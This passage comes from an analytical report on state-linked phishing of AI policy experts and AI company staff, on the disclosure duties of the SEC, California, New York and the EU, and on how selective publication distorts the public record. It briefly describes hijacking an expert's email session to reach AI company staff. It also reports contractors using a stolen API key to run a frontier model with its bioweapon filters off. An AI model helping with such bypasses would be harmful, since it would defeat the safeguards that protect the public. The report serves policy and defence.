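Proofpoint thinks the campaigns were probably meant to gather intelligence on how US AI policy and regulation are developing. According to Reuters, Proofpoint believes the targeting reflected an interest in policy "rather than technology theft alone". Stan omits "alone" and writes that the group was interested in policy rather than in stealing technology. The wording in Reuters is more cautious because it allows for both motives.

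The targets are the best evidence for this reading. Proofpoint saw fewer than ten targets, according to Stan. Think-tank analysts and law professors may have unpublished drafts, notes from meetings with officials, and early views on which rules are likely to pass, but they do not normally have model weights or an AI company's research methods. A government that learned of an export restriction in advance could tell its companies to buy chips before it took effect.

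The topics of the emails are weaker evidence because they had to suit the recipient, as did the complaint about ChatGPT in the SweetSpecter emails. However, the military's use of Claude would also interest a foreign government for its own sake.

TA419's history also supports Proofpoint's view, because the group was already targeting people who worked on defence, national security, energy and foreign policy. Mark Kelly and colleagues at Proofpoint, quoted by Sugue, call the interest in AI policy "an extension of that remit rather than a departure from it". AI had by then become a subject of US foreign policy through export controls and the dispute over distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model. A group told to follow US foreign policy would have come across AI without being told to look for it.

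Other campaigns linked to China have also targeted people who work on policy. In July and August 2025, TA415 posed as the U.S.-China Business Council, among others, to approach people who worked on US-China relations and trade (The Hacker News, 2025). Proofpoint thought the aim was probably to gather intelligence during trade talks. The emails in the name of John Moolenaar, the House committee chair, went out that July, days before US and Chinese officials met in Sweden. According to SecurityWeek, their likely purpose was to spy on organisations advising the Trump administration on the negotiations.

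Proofpoint's case is somewhat circular, in that the company uses the choice of targets as evidence both of TA419's alignment with China and of what the group wants. If the group turned out to be from somewhere else, analysts would need to reassess its purpose. But Proofpoint's reading of that purpose does not depend entirely on the China link, because a spy from any country who wrote only to policy experts would probably be interested in policy.

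The more serious complication is that TA419 also targets defence contractors, which do hold valuable technology. A policy expert's account could also help an attacker reach people at AI companies, because these experts correspond with the companies' policy staff and some know the researchers. With a stolen session, an attacker could read those exchanges and continue one from the expert's real address. An Anthropic employee who received such a message would see the correct name and address and the earlier conversation, so checking the sender would reveal nothing wrong. No public account describes TA419 doing this, and its emails in the name of an Anthropic employee were sent to people outside the company.

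## What companies have to disclose, and what the public record leaves out

DiMolfetta reported TA419's February email on October 1, 2026, at least seven months after the group sent it. The information came from Proofpoint, not Anthropic. Anthropic probably had no legal duty to report the email, since the attackers had only used an employee's name.

AI companies rarely have to disclose phishing attempts against their employees. The most relevant rules are a US securities rule for listed companies, state laws in California and New York, and the EU's AI Act. None of them requires a company to report a failed phishing email, and many successful attacks would also fall below their reporting thresholds.

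### Listed companies in the United States

A company listed in the US must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, in a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely impact on the company, according to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*. Anthropic would come under this rule by listing its shares on Nasdaq, as it plans to do in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on October 26, 2026.

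An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A blocked phishing email would not meet that test, and a stolen password would meet it only if the thief did serious damage with it. Investors would want to know if a competitor could use a stolen training method to catch up, but stolen research notes are harder to judge because the company would first have to work out which notes the thief had read and what they were worth.

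That work can take weeks, and the four days don't start until the company has decided, though the rule forbids unreasonable delay in deciding. The US attorney general can also postpone a filing that would endanger national security or public safety, which might well be the case if a foreign spy were found inside an AI company.

The required details do not expressly include how the attacker got in. A company could probably report that someone had gained unauthorised access to an employee's account without saying whether a caller had tricked the employee by posing as the IT department.

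Companies can voluntarily report less serious incidents under Item 8.01 of Form 8-K. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed incidents on the form since April 2024. Of these, 26 used the voluntary item and 15 the mandatory one. Some companies therefore disclose more than they must, but thousands of companies are listed in the US, and 41 is tiny compared with the number of phishing attempts they receive.

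The rule may not last. Several banking associations asked the SEC to rescind it in May 2025 and were still asking in April 2026. The *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026), from the securities industry association SIFMA and its allies, argues that Item 8.01 and companies' regular reports are enough. Without Item 1.05, companies would still have to tell investors about material risks but would have more freedom over when and how.

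### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours (Mayer Brown, 2025). A developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025).

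The law requires companies to report unauthorised access to model weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a spy phished an engineer, copied the weights and ran the model in another country, the company would not have to report it unless someone was killed or injured as a result. The law's list of reportable incidents does not include the theft of passwords, research methods or internal discussions.

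New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has a shorter deadline. Developers must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of establishing that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). However, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the same condition about death or bodily injury as California's law.

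According to National Law Review, an earlier version of the New York law would have required developers to report the theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, if this provided clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Lawmakers later replaced its definition of a reportable incident with one close to California's, so the 72-hour deadline now applies to far fewer break-ins.

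The public will not see much of what companies do report. According to CalMatters (2025), Californians cannot obtain the reports through public records requests, and even the governor and legislators may receive copies with trade secrets removed. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce an annual report containing only anonymised and combined information.

On New York's reporting form, developers will give the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved their internal use of a model, according to IRMI. Neither this list nor the SEC's rule has a separate item for how an intruder got in.

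New York also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from transfer by insiders or outsiders. Readers will therefore learn which defences a company says it has, but not how often attackers have got past them.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators without undue delay. Most of the detail is in a July 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to help show compliance. According to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused, citing "legal uncertainties". Meta still has to obey the Act.

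The code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the theft of model weights as an example. The theft counts even if it injures nobody, which makes the code much stricter than the two state laws on this point. A company that doesn't yet have all the facts must send what it knows and record what is missing.

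It is less clear what else counts as serious. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting incidents among the questions the code leaves open, so companies have some leeway. The European Commission has since published a reporting template, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, though a template is mainly useful for deciding what to include in a report, and less so for deciding when to send one.

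Under the code, a company reporting a serious incident should also include any patterns from its monitoring that seem connected, which can include data on near misses. This covers only monitoring of the model after its release, so blocked phishing emails to staff would probably not qualify. Even if they did, the company would have to report them only when they seemed connected to a serious incident.

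### Which attacks on staff would count

Applied to phishing, the rules give roughly these answers:

| What the attackers achieve | US securities rule | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter or an employee stops them | No report | No report | No report |
| They steal a password but take nothing with it | Almost never | No report | Probably no report |
| They copy research notes | Only if material to investors | No report | Unclear |
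| They copy model weights | Almost certainly | Only if death, injury or a catastrophe follows | Report within five days |

The answers for stolen passwords and research notes are the least certain, because they depend on how regulators interpret "material" and "serious".

Other laws cover customers' personal data. The EU's data protection regulation generally gives a company 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach that puts people at risk, and US states have their own laws on notifying people whose data was stolen. Nobody outside the company has a similar right to hear about a stolen training method, which may partly explain why the public knows more about stolen contact lists, such as those from Mixpanel and Google, than about stolen research.

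OpenAI did not tell the public or the police about the 2023 forum breach. A private company that suffered the same loss today could also keep it secret without breaking any of the three US rules in the table. A listed company could too, if it decided that the loss was not material.

### What companies volunteer

Some of what the public knows comes from disclosures that no law clearly required, such as OpenAI's October 2024 account of the SweetSpecter emails. Anthropic has also disclosed at least one embarrassing security failure. According to its August 2026 risk report, contractors at some of its data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to get an API key, then used models without permission, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models at the time.

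The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors did not take model weights or reach customer data.

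This was not a phishing case, because these people already worked for the suppliers and, as far as is known, deceived no one, but it is a useful example of how to read a company's figures. The 90 minutes measure how fast Anthropic responded once it was told about the problem. The several weeks are a better measure of its monitoring, which had apparently missed the problem. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both figures, since it could have made itself look better by publishing only the first.

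Anthropic writes much more about how criminals and spies misuse its products than about attacks on its staff. In September 2026 it published a long report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 by spyware vendors, state-sponsored propagandists and others. WDBO quotes the company as saying that "we have a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services". Anthropic could make a similar argument for disclosing attacks on its staff, since other AI companies would benefit from the warning. Its only known public statement about such attacks is the brief passage on fake job applicants in its stock market filing.

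It is easier for a company to publish a report about customers misusing its products than one about attackers deceiving its employees. A misuse report shows the company catching the wrongdoers, but to disclose that an employee was deceived, the company has to admit that its own defences failed.

### How selective publication misleads

Suppose that two AI companies each face 200 phishing attempts in a year. Company A stops all of them, while 20 succeed against Company B. Each company publishes 5% of the attempts it blocked and none of the successful ones. All the figures here are invented:

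| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 | 200 |
| Successful | 0 | 20 |
| Blocked | 200 | 180 |
| Published by the company | 10 | 9 |

The public reads about ten blocked attempts at A and nine at B. The companies look equally safe, and if anything B looks slightly safer because it seems to attract fewer attacks, even though one attempt in ten got through there. Every published statement is true, so checking each one would not reveal the difference.

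The number of published cases also depends on how much a company chooses to disclose. If company A published 20% of its blocked attempts, the public would see 40 attempts at A and nine at B, and might conclude that attackers were far more interested in A. OpenAI appears more often in the known cases than any other AI developer. Attackers may prefer it because it makes the best-known product, but it also publishes regular threat reports and attracts more press attention than most of its competitors.

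Leaks, lawsuits and outside researchers make some undisclosed attacks public. Suppose each successful attack has a 10% chance of becoming public in one of these ways, independently of the others. The chance that none of B's 20 becomes public is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%. For a company with only two successful attacks, the chance is 81%. A clean public record is therefore fairly good evidence against a long series of successful attacks, but very poor evidence against one or two, even though a single success may be enough for a spy.

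In practice, leaks are correlated, because a company with unhappy employees or a determined reporter investigating it will leak more of everything. Leaks also take time, as news of the forum breach did, so the lack of reported incidents in the past year is even weaker evidence that none occurred than the calculation suggests.

These totals leave out attacks that nobody noticed. A company with poor monitoring could publish everything it knows and still look safer than a competitor that investigates every odd login. Security firms such as Proofpoint fill only part of this gap, because they mainly see their own customers' email.

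### Official warnings

In June 2026, the FBI warned that Chinese operatives were using job boards such as LinkedIn to get information from Americans, according to *The FBI Warns That Chinese Spies Are Using Job Boards Like LinkedIn* (Clark, 2026). An AI researcher could easily be approached this way, but the warning was not specifically about AI companies.

In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based AI firms of using distillation to copy abilities from the American AI products Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation requires access to the product but doesn't require deceiving an employee.

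The FBI issued a third warning on December 5, saying that attackers had been using AI since at least October against organisations in several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement. The FBI did not identify the attackers or the agencies they had targeted (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

None of these three warnings is specifically about phishing of AI company staff. The distillation warning comes closest, because it shows that US agencies believe Chinese firms want American AI technology badly enough to copy it on a large scale. A firm that can learn a lot through distillation has less need to phish anyone, though distillation would not give it the weights or the developers' research notes. Officials may also have warned the companies privately, as they often do when the details are secret.

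### The reasons for saying little

A company that explains how it caught an attacker may teach others what to avoid, and RANE's *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules* reports that some security experts had this concern about the SEC's rule. The concern is strongest for technical details. If OpenAI had specified which control blocked the SweetSpecter emails, the group could have tested new attachments until one got through. Disclosing that an employee gave a caller a code is much less of a concern, because attackers already know that asking for one works.

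Investigators may also need time before a company discloses an attack. Attackers who learn that they have been found can change their servers and delete evidence, so a company that is still watching an intruder has good reason to wait. This justifies a delay only until the investigation ends.

Protecting employees is another fair reason to withhold details. Colleagues could often identify a deceived researcher from the team and the date alone, and people who expect public embarrassment are less likely to report their mistakes. A company can protect them by leaving out the team and the date, or by combining several cases.

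According to DLA Piper's *The Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* (2025), the banking associations also argued in their petition to the SEC that premature disclosure can create insurance and liability problems, and that the rule discourages frank internal communication and routine information sharing. This is plausible, because lawyers tend to restrict what staff write about an incident if a filing or a lawsuit may follow, though the argument also suits companies that would rather not disclose anything.

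### The case for sharing more

Security teams at other AI companies most need the details of an attack, because they can warn their staff about the pretext and block the attackers' servers. They need this information within hours or days and can get it privately, so a public filing weeks later is a poor substitute. In the SweetSpecter case, the private tip and Proofpoint's quick publication met this need fairly well.

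Investors, customers and lawmakers have to judge whether a company can protect its technology. A yearly total of successful attacks would be more useful to them than an account of one blocked email. A company could publish how often attackers got working access by deceiving someone, the most sensitive thing they reached, and whether its own monitoring detected them first. This information wouldn't tell an attacker much about how to get in.

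The totals would mean little unless companies counted the same way. The financial company in the NCSC's guide received 1,800 copies of the same false invoice, which one company might record as a single attempt and another as 1,800. Successful attacks are easier to count consistently, which is a good reason to start with them.

A company that published such figures alone would probably put itself at a disadvantage. Journalists would compare its 20 successful attacks with a competitor that had published nothing, and customers might move to that competitor, which could have had 40. Better monitoring would make the company look even worse, because it would find more attacks. This is the strongest argument for a legal requirement that applies to every large developer. California already has an office that collects incident reports and will publish combined figures. Lawmakers could have it also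 count intrusions that succeeded by deceiving staff, even if nobody has been hurt yet.
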